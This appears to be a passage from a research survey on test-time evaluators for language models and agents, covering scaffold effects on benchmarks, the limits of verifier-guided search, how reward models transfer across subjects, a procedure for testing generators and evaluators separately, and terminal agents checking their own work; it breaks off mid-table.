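| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the two setups differ by 80 points. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the cases both setups solved, so the extra points did not come from a larger budget.

The gap was somewhat smaller for the next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it did so only with the provider adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

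OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and compress old context. The Decoder reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official setup and that this setup discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that the official scores use the same conditions for every provider so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, since OpenAI's setup measures what a customer can get from the model and the official one compares models under equal conditions.

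These are among the largest scaffold effects on record. The change was in how much of its earlier work the model could still use. A selector can't explain the effects, because neither setup uses a learned scorer to pick from several candidates.

### Scaffold changes that hardly matter

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a popular software benchmark, often because the tests demanded something the instructions never mentioned. They then ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on the 642 remaining tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and set no time limit on commands. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest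 in brackets.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Scores varied across scaffolds by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling. Dan and colleagues calculate that the task explains 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest is variation between runs. The scaffold had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under mini-swe-agent as under Pi.

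*RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can turn one photograph of a room into code for a 3D simulation of it, with doors and drawers that open. The score, out of 100, combines appearance, layout and moving parts. The main comparison ran each model in its developer's own scaffold. On 30 of the tasks, the researchers also ran three models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and in mini-swe-agent, which provides only a command line.

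| Model | Developer's scaffold | Claude Code | Bare command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20.2 | 18.0 | 22.4 |

All three models did slightly better on the bare command line than in their own developer's scaffold. The amount of reasoning affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than the scaffold did. Its average rose from 36.4 at medium effort to 48.9 at the highest setting.

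Claude Opus 5.5 led with 56.1 in Claude Code. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead to better 3D perception and error correction, not to its scaffold. The other models' results support this, because GPT-6 Astra was still 12 points behind when it also ran in Claude Code. The published comparison has no result for Opus 5.5 on the bare command line, so it doesn't show how much Opus would lose there.

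### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about units. Whether an attempt succeeds is a yes-or-no outcome, and most of its variance comes from differences between tasks and from luck. Even a large scaffold effect is a small share of that. Take two scaffolds that score 56% and 84%, like the best and worst for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, with equal numbers of attempts. The scaffold would explain

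0.14² / (0.70 × 0.30) = 9%

of the variance, where 0.14 is each scaffold's distance from the average score of 0.70. A share of 0.3% is small by any standard, but it isn't comparable with a gap of 28 points.

Scores near 100% also leave little for a scaffold to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, scores ranged across scaffolds by 22 points for Inkling and 8 for Kimi K3, compared with 7.5 and 1.7 on the full set.

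The choice of models matters as well. Zhang and colleagues' calculation, applied to the nine overall scores from SWE-Bench Pro V2, gives an average variance of 3.7 between scaffolds and 16.8 between models. The scaffold variance is about a fifth of the model variance here, instead of nearly eight times as large. Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models, while the three scaffolds are all competent. Researchers will therefore find that scaffolds matter more than models if they pick very different scaffolds and similar models, and less if they do the opposite.

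The studies also removed different things. A strong model with a command line can search files, edit them and run tests without special tools for each job, so it loses little performance when those tools are removed. The agents in RIFT could still use the command line to render the scene and check its physics. A model has no such substitute for reasoning that the scaffold has deleted. It can write better notes, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup rose with more reasoning effort, which suggests that it did, but the gap remained large.

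*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. This *inter-scaffold reliability*, where 1 means complete agreement, ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Many of the estimates rest on little data. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, the source of the 34-point gaps, the data contain 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so hardly any models ran under both scaffolds. Adding tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

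### Removing a scaffold or removing a selector

A large drop after a scaffold change may have nothing to do with an evaluator. An invented example, using the two factors from the start of the report, shows why:

| System | A correct attempt exists | The system picks it, given that it exists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Fewer tools, same selector | 60% | 85% | 51% |
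| Same tools, worse selector | 80% | 64% | 51% |

Both changes lower accuracy by 17 points. In the second row, the evaluator is as good as before, but the agent produces fewer correct attempts to choose from. Someone who saw only the accuracy could not tell the two cases apart.

Most scaffold swaps are even harder to interpret, because they change tools, prompts, memory and budgets together. Starace points out this problem in the comparisons with ReAct, which had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points for Opus therefore reflect the tools as well as the structure.

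The planner-executor and the planner-actor-rater had the same tools, but only the second includes a rater, so comparing them is the closest Starace's study comes to testing a checker. The results were mixed. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with the rater and 86.0% without it. On the easier ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with the planner-executor, about 23 points below its best scaffold. The two scaffolds also divide up the work differently, so the score differences can't be attributed to the rater alone.

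The rater may matter less than one would expect, judging by how often the agent recovered from errors. When a tool call failed on the harder questions, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% with the planner-executor and 57% with the rater. Most of the improvement over ReAct therefore appeared without a rater. However, the errors differed between scaffolds, so this comparison is only suggestive.

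In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the step from the improved scaffold to the full one looks more like adding an evaluator. It raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points, GPT-5.4's by 5 and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5. But it added four things at once: self-checks after every step, output validation, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier saved state. Returning to an earlier state could help an agent even if its judgement hasn't improved, just as backtracking helped the search method VGB recover from an evaluator's errors.

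Changing one part at a time is more informative, even when the part is small. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a scaffold into the agent's role, procedure, tools and memory, and edit each separately. They noticed that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting, which left an empty patch to grade. Adding a step that inspects the patch before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. This step only prevents a clerical mistake, so the gain does not measure whether the model can tell a correct patch from a wrong one.

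The effect of selection is easiest to isolate when the attempts are finished before the evaluator sees them. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, the verifier chose among completed attempts, so removing it would have left the generator, tools, prompts and budget unchanged. Under the Capy scaffold, the attempts it chose scored 3.4 points higher than an average attempt. Unlike the gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which are about ten times as large, this difference measures the verifier's effect.

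An evaluator's effect is harder to isolate when the evaluator acts during the work. If a rater's comments go into the next attempt, switching the rater off changes the later attempts as well as the choice of when to stop. The same is true of KataGo, where the value head helps determine which positions the search examines. KataGo's value and policy heads also share one network, so every defence that retrained or replaced that network changed both. Later attacks on the defended versions therefore show that the whole system is still weak against ring-shaped groups, but not how much of the weakness lies in the value head rather than the policy head.

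## What happens on harder problems and in new domains

On harder problems the generator writes fewer correct answers, so the evaluator has to find them among more wrong ones. The evaluator may also be less accurate on problems that differ from those it was trained on. Beam search is especially vulnerable to both changes because it relies on the evaluator at every step.

### Guided search against independent attempts

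In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH-500. Their two evaluators were an outcome value model, which learns from finished solutions to predict whether a partial one will reach the right answer, and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd.

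They measured coverage and gave search and repeated sampling the same number of finished solutions. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 points with one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH-500, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows how far search was ahead of repeated sampling (+) or behind it (−) on MATH-500, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 is the hardest. In the last two rows, the training data left out the level being tested.

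| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
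| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

An invented example shows how search's lead over independent attempts can reverse. Suppose a generator solves a ten-step problem 10% of the time. If a search keeps one path, and that path is good with 85% probability at each step, it succeeds about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), twice as often as a single attempt. With 32 paths, the search might keep at least one good path with 95% probability at each step, and so succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). But 32 independent attempts include a correct one about 97% of the time. The independent attempts don't share early mistakes, whereas a search that drops every good path at step two fails on all 32 paths.

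The search also used more computation than the comparison shows, because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept. Its lead with one solution may therefore come partly from the extra candidates. With 32 solutions, it fell behind despite generating about eight times as many steps. When Yu and colleagues kept eight paths and generated still more candidates per step, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

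Leaving Level 5 problems out of training increased the value model's deficit on them from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The process reward model's deficit grew by only 1.3 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 134 Level 5 problems in MATH-500, and its lead with one solution rose. The evidence that unfamiliar problems make guided search worse therefore comes mainly from the value model. The generator had not trained on Level 5 problems either, so the value model's larger deficit can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

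Coverage can also be higher than final-answer accuracy. As Yu and colleagues point out, the two are equal only if something can reliably pick out the correct solution, as a proof checker can. Otherwise the system has to choose among 32 solutions, and repeated sampling could lose much of its advantage in that step.

Gan and colleagues, who trained the evaluator that estimates when a step breaks or repairs the reasoning, report some evidence on final answers. Their generator, Qwen3-1.7B, solves 65.8% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. Using an ordinary process reward model, trained on human step labels, to choose among finished solutions raised this to 76.0%, averaged over budgets from 8 to 128. When the same kind of evaluator guided a beam search, accuracy was only 60% to 62%, below the single-attempt rate. Their own evaluator reached 78.3% when choosing among finished solutions and 76%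 to 80% in beam search, so guiding a beam search with a learned evaluator does not always lower accuracy.

### Why most failures happen at selection

Yu and colleagues then examined the problems that value-model search failed to solve with eight paths and 64 candidates per step. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could finish it correctly at least once in 16 tries, or in four tries on GSM8K. They attributed a failure to generation if no candidate at some step was valid, and to selection if there were valid candidates but the search kept none of them.

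These definitions overlap, because a search that has dropped every valid path will usually generate no valid candidates afterwards. The published shares add up to 100%, so presumably each failure counts only once, under whichever error came first. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the generator and the problems.

The share is so high partly because 64 candidates make generation failures rare. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being valid, the 64 will include at least one valid candidate 96% of the time. Eight chosen at random will include one only 34% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator. With fewer candidates, generation would account for more of the failures.

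The test for validity is also easy to pass. A partial solution that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing. To keep such a partial solution, the evaluator may have to distinguish a 5% chance of success from no chance, which is much harder than spotting an obvious error.

Failed selections were most common where few of the candidates were valid. This helps explain why search falls further behind on harder problems. In another test, the researchers generated up to 256 candidates for the first step alone. The share of problems with a valid candidate kept rising, but the share where the evaluator selected a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

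### Relying less on the evaluator

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One chooses at random which paths to keep, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / temperature), so a higher temperature gives the scores less influence. The other finishes each partial solution once and scores the finished version. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the search kept a valid path when one was available.

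| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score of one finished version | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. A nearly random draw therefore did better than the evaluator's top eight on the levels left out of training.

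That doesn't mean the evaluator ranks worse than chance, because this measure also rises with the variety of the paths. If eight paths each have an independent 20% chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 83% of the time. Eight near-copies that succeed or fail together, each with a 40% chance, will include a valid one only 40% of the time.

A footnote explains that the same evaluator scored the finished versions, so the last row suggests only that the evaluator judges finished solutions better than unfinished ones. The paper interprets the row as evidence for relying less on the evaluator. The researchers measured both remedies only at the selection stage, so it is unclear whether a whole search would solve more problems with them.

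### Do maths evaluators work in other subjects?

Some recent results are encouraging. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check maths solutions by reasoning forwards and backwards and running Python code. It scored 70.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 57.1% for the same model without this training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it scored 66% compared with 40%. However, the comparison doesn't include a majority vote, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model without this training reached 63% on HotpotQA.

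Transfer can also go from code to maths. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. It scored 79.9 on the maths part of RM-Bench, compared with 75.0 for SkyworkRM-8B, a general reward model. Its lead on code was smaller, with 76.9 compared with 73.6.

A lower score in a new subject doesn't necessarily mean that transfer has failed. In *GPRM* (2026), a process reward model built for maths had a ranking accuracy of 0.71 on MATH and 0.58 on the science questions in GPQA. Athene-RM-70B, a much larger general reward model, fell further, from 0.79 to 0.59, so GPQA is apparently hard for evaluators of every kind.

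The clearest comparison between subjects comes from an older paper, *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. The system then took a weighted majority vote, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to its evaluator score. The last two columns show the gain over an ordinary majority vote, in percentage points.

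| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen's maths evaluator | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| All except maths | 56.6% | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Each subject has at most 150 questions, so a gain of one point is about one and a half more correct answers, and the small differences mean little. But Qwen's evaluator clearly helped more in maths than in most other subjects. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because a majority vote does about as well in psychology as in maths.

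A better evaluator could have found more of the right answers in law. Zeng and colleagues trained a maths evaluator further on solutions from all 14 subjects and called the result VersaPRM. In law, it gained 7.9 points over the majority vote, compared with 1.3 for Qwen's evaluator, though law was no longer a new subject for VersaPRM.

To check whether VersaPRM had only learned the format of the questions, the researchers trained one evaluator on the maths questions alone and another on an equal number of questions from all subjects. The second did better in maths and in the other subjects, so the variety of subjects mattered.

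Its training labels came from a larger Llama model, which marked the first wrong step in each solution. From a small manual check, the researchers estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Without the right answer and a definition of a bad step, the labelling model's agreement with the manual check fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions it had marked as fully correct.

*ContextPRM* (2025) reports larger gains from an evaluator that judges whether each step follows from the one before. Across nine subjects far from maths, it gained 6.5 points over a majority vote, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for maths evaluators. Training on psychology alone brought an average gain of 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for philosophy alone and 1.2 for history alone. The paper attributes the gains to the evaluator learning logical structure, which it says transfers better than facts.

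One of its own examples doesn't fit that explanation. The question is which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The solution claims that it is biotin, but the right answer is riboflavin. The new evaluator scored the claim at 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it at 0.98. The solution's conclusion follows logically from the claim, so an evaluator has to know some biochemistry to reject it.

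Code seems to be closer to maths than law is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, used a maths-trained process reward model to choose among eight programs. The table shows this model's gains over a majority vote with two generators. For the smaller generator, it also shows the gains of an evaluator trained on code.

| Benchmark | Maths evaluator, 7B generator | Code evaluator, 7B generator | Maths evaluator, 32B generator |
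|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +4.5 | +2.7 | +5.7 |
| MBPP+ | +3.6 | +4.9 | +1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +7.0 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| BigCodeBench | +3.5 | +1.6 | +0.7 |

The maths evaluator did better than the code evaluator on three of the four benchmarks. Their training data came from different sources, so the result may partly reflect better labels in maths.

Which kind of evaluator works best may depend on the subject. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds under the same conditions in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. In maths, process reward models beat ordinary reward models that output only a score. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the two did about equally well. The best overall was a reward model that writes out a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict, but it took about 100 times as long per solution as the models that output only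 a score.

### Harder problems, another generator or another standard

A "new domain" can mean harder problems, answers from a different generator, or a different standard of correctness. Each can change the results even if the evaluator stays the same.

On harder problems, fewer candidates are right, so false positives put a lower ceiling on the accuracy of rejection sampling. For the verifier in the earlier example, which accepts 10% of wrong answers, the ceiling drops from 71% to 53% if the generator is right one time in ten instead of one time in five. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N has the same ceiling if the evaluator only accepts or rejects. Rejecting correct answers only means that the system needs more samples.

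Their measurements suggest that real evaluators are vulnerable to this. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator approved 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. If 90% of a generator's steps are correct, that evaluator judges 89% of all steps correctly. If only 60% are correct, the same evaluator judges 69% correctly.

Yu and colleagues report results by difficulty level within one subject, but these results don't separate the evaluator's errors from the generator's lower success rate on harder problems. The comparison between maths and psychology changes the subject while keeping the success rate about the same.

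The effect of the generator is easier to isolate. Gan and colleagues used the same evaluators on the same MATH-500 problems with six generators. The process reward model trained on human step labels raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 43.6% to 57.2% but lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's from 51.6% to 46.0%. The two generators had fairly similar success rates before the evaluator was applied, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why it helped one and hurt the other.

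The style of the solutions is a more likely cause. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's often make a mistake and then correct it, while the human labels in PRM800K stop at the first error. Lee and colleagues found that process reward models did particularly badly on solutions that recover from an error. An evaluator that rejects a solution whenever it judges one step to be bad is also more likely to reject sound solutions when they are long. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently, it will reject about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 55% of sound forty-step ones.

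In Chen and colleagues' results, too, moving to a stronger generator reduced the maths evaluator's gain on three of the four code benchmarks. Gains in maths itself vary just as much. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tested best-of-8 in maths with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator. Qwen's evaluator averaged 76.1% and Math-Shepherd 71.9%, compared with 75.8% for a majority vote. The 0.3-point gain of Qwen's evaluator over majority vote is close to the 0.4 points in law from Zeng and colleagues, but this is not good evidence that the evaluator transfers perfectly, because the two figures come from different generators and selection methods.

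The evidence is weakest on what happens when the standard of correctness changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that checking the final answer is adequate in maths but not in medicine, finance or science, where a right answer reached by bad reasoning can do harm. But the tests on MMLU-Pro count a legal or medical solution as correct if it ends with the right letter. The code benchmarks use a different standard, since a program has to pass tests, but the task and the generator usually change too, which makes the effect of the standard hard to isolate.

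*ContextPRM* comes closest to changing only the standard. A language model relabelled VersaPRM's training solutions, this time also marking steps that were true but didn't follow from the step before. It found an error in 25% of the solutions that the old labels had called fully correct, though some of the new verdicts may reflect the change of labelling model. Training on the new labels, with no other change, improved results outside maths by only 0.8 points. That test still counted only the final letter, so it could not show whether the evaluator had become better at choosing sound arguments.

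## How to test generator, evaluator and search separately

When a system does worse on new problems, a developer can find out whether the generator, the evaluator or the search is at fault by storing the generator's answers, labeling them without using the evaluator, and then changing one part at a time.

### A procedure

For a system that scores finished answers, the steps are:

1. Draw several independent answers to each problem and store their full text. This is the candidate pool. A pool larger than the intended budget gives steadier results.
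2. Label each answer right or wrong by a method that doesn't involve the evaluator, such as a proof checker, a larger set of tests, or an expert who hasn't seen the scores.
3. Calculate the single-sample success rate, which is the share of answers that are right, and the coverage.
4. Have every evaluator score the same pool, and record which answer each would return.
5. Compare those choices with a random choice, a majority vote and an oracle, which picks a right answer whenever the pool contains one.
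6. Repeat the comparison at smaller budgets.
7. Check the evaluator's calibration and its highest scores.
8. Repeat everything with a new generator on the same problems, then with the old generator in a new domain.

Step 6 needs no new answers. Suppose a problem has K stored answers, of which c are right. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance that N answers drawn from the pool include a right one is

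1 − C(K − c, N) / C(K, N)

For best-of-N, the answer with the r-th highest score wins if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 answers all rank below it, which has a chance of

C(K − r, N − 1) / C(K, N)

When 4 of a problem's 16 answers are drawn at random, best-of-4 selects the top-scoring answer overall 25% of the time and the second-highest 20%. Adding up these chances for all the correct answers gives the accuracy of best-of-4 on that problem.

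Majority voting has no such simple formula, but drawing random subsets of stored answers works well. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) stored 16 answers per question and drew 200 random subsets at each budget. Repeating the analysis with different random draws changed no comparison by more than 0.36 percentage points.

### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a generator writes eight answers to each of 100 problems, and a developer labels all 800.

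| How the system picks an answer | Problems solved | Gain over a random choice | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (same as one sample) | 50 | | |
| Evaluator's top score (best-of-8) | 62 | 12 | 40% |
| Majority vote | 63 | 13 | 43% |
| Oracle (coverage) | 80 | 30 | 100% |

Selecting answers with the evaluator raised accuracy by 12 points. Perfect selection from the same answers would have raised it by 30, so the evaluator achieved 40% of the possible gain. A majority vote, which uses no evaluator, did slightly better than the evaluator.

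The one-problem difference between the vote and the evaluator means little. If only the evaluator was right on 9 problems and only the vote was right on 10, the standard error of the difference is about √19 / 100, or 4.4 points. The developer can conclude that the evaluator has shown no advantage over voting, but not that it is worse.

Many of the 100 problems don't test selection. Suppose all eight answers are right on 30 problems and all eight are wrong on 20. Any selection method solves the first 30 and fails on the other 20. On the 50 mixed problems, which have both right and wrong answers, a random choice solves 20, the evaluator 32 and the vote 33. Reporting results on the mixed problems makes it easier to see how much the evaluator helps.

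Now suppose the developer switches to a stronger generator. One sample solves 62 problems, best-of-8 solves 66 and coverage is 84. Users see the best-of-8 score rise from 62 to 66 because the generator is better. The evaluator has become less useful, since it now adds only 4 of a possible 22 points (18%) over a single sample.

The evaluator's success rate on covered problems would not have shown this, because it rose slightly, from 62 out of 80 (78%) to 66 out of 84 (79%). A random choice would have improved more, from 63% to 74%, because more of the new generator's answers are right. That is why step 5 includes a random choice.

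The developer should similarly check calibration on the answers the system returns. The scores for all 800 answers might average 0.50, matching the 50% that are right, while the scores for the 100 selected answers average 0.80 and only 62% of those answers are right. The developer should also check the highest scores separately, as in the audit from *Whether or Where?*.

A stored pool of answers isn't enough to test beam search or tree search, because the evaluator affects which answers the generator writes. The developer can instead run the same search once with the real evaluator and once with random scores. The random run shows what the search achieves without the evaluator, and the difference between the two runs shows what the evaluator adds. Artificial verifiers with a known error rate, like those in *Test-Time Self-Play*, can show how accurate the evaluator needs to be. Yu and colleagues'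 method then helps locate the errors by attributing each failure to generation or selection.

### A scoring error that hid the evaluator

Mirzaei's July 2026 study shows how easily an evaluation can leave out the evaluator by accident. It tested small Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. In its version of best-of-N, the model writes eight answers, then reads them all and picks the one it judges most likely to be correct, so the generator is also the evaluator.

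The analysis program regraded every stored record. When a record contained a list of answers, the program took the most common one as the result. This was correct for methods that end in a vote, but best-of-N also stored its eight candidates as a list. The program therefore ignored the model's choice and reported majority-voting accuracy as best-of-N accuracy.

Nothing in the results looked odd. Mirzaei calculated the accuracy of the model's choices separately and found the mistake because the best-of-N results in the main table matched the majority vote to the decimal place in all four settings. According to the paper's account of the error, the real results were 8 to 17 points lower, but its table shows differences of 5.3 to 17.3 points. With the error, best-of-N looked slightly better than majority voting with the same compute. After the correction, it was worse in all four settings and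 clearly worse in three.

The error seems to remain in one appendix, which reports the majority vote's 58.0% as the smallest model's best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500. The model's own choices scored 46.7%.

Mirzaei later added a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows all six settings. The single-sample figures come from a separate pool, so they are only an approximate baseline for random choice.

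| Model and benchmark | One sample | Model's choice from eight | Majority vote over the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The models' choices were hardly better than a single sample, and the 3-billion-parameter model's were worse on both benchmarks. The smallest model probably did poorly because it chose the first listed answer about three-quarters of the time, which is close to choosing at random. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched the vote, mainly because it usually chose the majority answer. When its choice differed from the vote and only one was right, it was usually the vote.

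A developer can test for this kind of mistake by running the scoring code with a fake evaluator that picks a wrong answer whenever there is one. If the reported accuracy doesn't fall sharply, the code isn't using the evaluator's choices.

Missing records can also distort results. In Mirzaei's first runs, 151 best-of-N requests failed because eight long solutions didn't fit within the server's limit. Long solutions usually belong to hard problems, so the remaining questions were easier. For the smallest model on MATH-500, a single answer scored 67.9% on the 78 remaining questions but 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei reran the failed requests, then recalculated the main figures with a second analysis program. The results matched, though both programs use the same code to grade answers.

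### Agents that check their own work

A terminal agent works by typing commands, so its candidate solution is the state of a computer, not a piece of text. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, developed a way to label these states. In September 2026 they reported results for ten models, each run three times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under the Terminus-2 scaffold. The method has three steps:

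1. Language models read the record of each attempt and mark the command after which the agent first had a complete solution.
2. The researchers start a fresh copy of the environment, replay the recorded commands up to that point and run the benchmark's official tests.
3. They compare the test result with the outcome of the agent's own first round of checks after that point.

In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that addition is commutative. It wrote a full proof, found an error by compiling it, and repaired it successfully. When the researchers replayed the unrepaired proof, it failed the official tests. The final score alone would not have shown this failure.

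The table gives the results for the weakest of the ten agents, for one of the strongest and for the average.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 12.0% | 49.2% | 31.9% |
| Wrong solutions in which the agent detected an error | 69.8% | 49.6% | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the agent's checks | 92.6% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
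| Solutions that passed and were correct, as a share of all that passed | 29.8% | 64.2% | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 23.7% | 75.5% | 49.4% |
| Final accuracy | 26.6% | 78.7% | 57.3% |

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, but they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. When a solution failed the check, it was wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct, because only about half of those that passed were.

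A pass from GPT-5.5 was more than twice as likely to be right as one from Qwen3.5-9B, even though GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors. This was because many more of GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct. If half of each agent's first solutions had been correct, then at the detection rates in the table, about 75% of Qwen's passes and 64% of GPT-5.5's would have been right.

That doesn't show that Qwen is the better checker, because each agent checked only its own work and GPT-5.5's mistakes may have been harder to find. To compare the agents as evaluators, researchers could have every agent check the same set of recorded solutions.

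The figures also depend on what counts as a check. A check that a file exists passes if the file is there, even if this is little evidence about the rest of the task. In 74% of cases, the three language models that read the records agreed exactly on where the first solution was complete. On 20 records that people had checked, the models' labeling accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%. The replay was more reliable and gave a valid result in 98% of cases.

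Separating the stages also shows why training helped. Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model takes over a finished solution, checks it and repairs it. Final accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 points. Better checking and repair account for 7.2 of those points, and better first solutions for the other 5.5, although the models were trained to imitate only the checking and repair.

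Researchers should also record how often a check changes anything. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model retries if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct and never retried, so its reported Reflexion result was the same as answering once.

### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Several groups released benchmarks for agent verifiers in 2026. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 246 attempts at web tasks and used them to test two existing verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before seeing the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

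Each cell gives the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepted, then the share of successful attempts that it rejected.

| Verifier | Model | 140 attempts labeled in-house | 106 attempts labeled by outside annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
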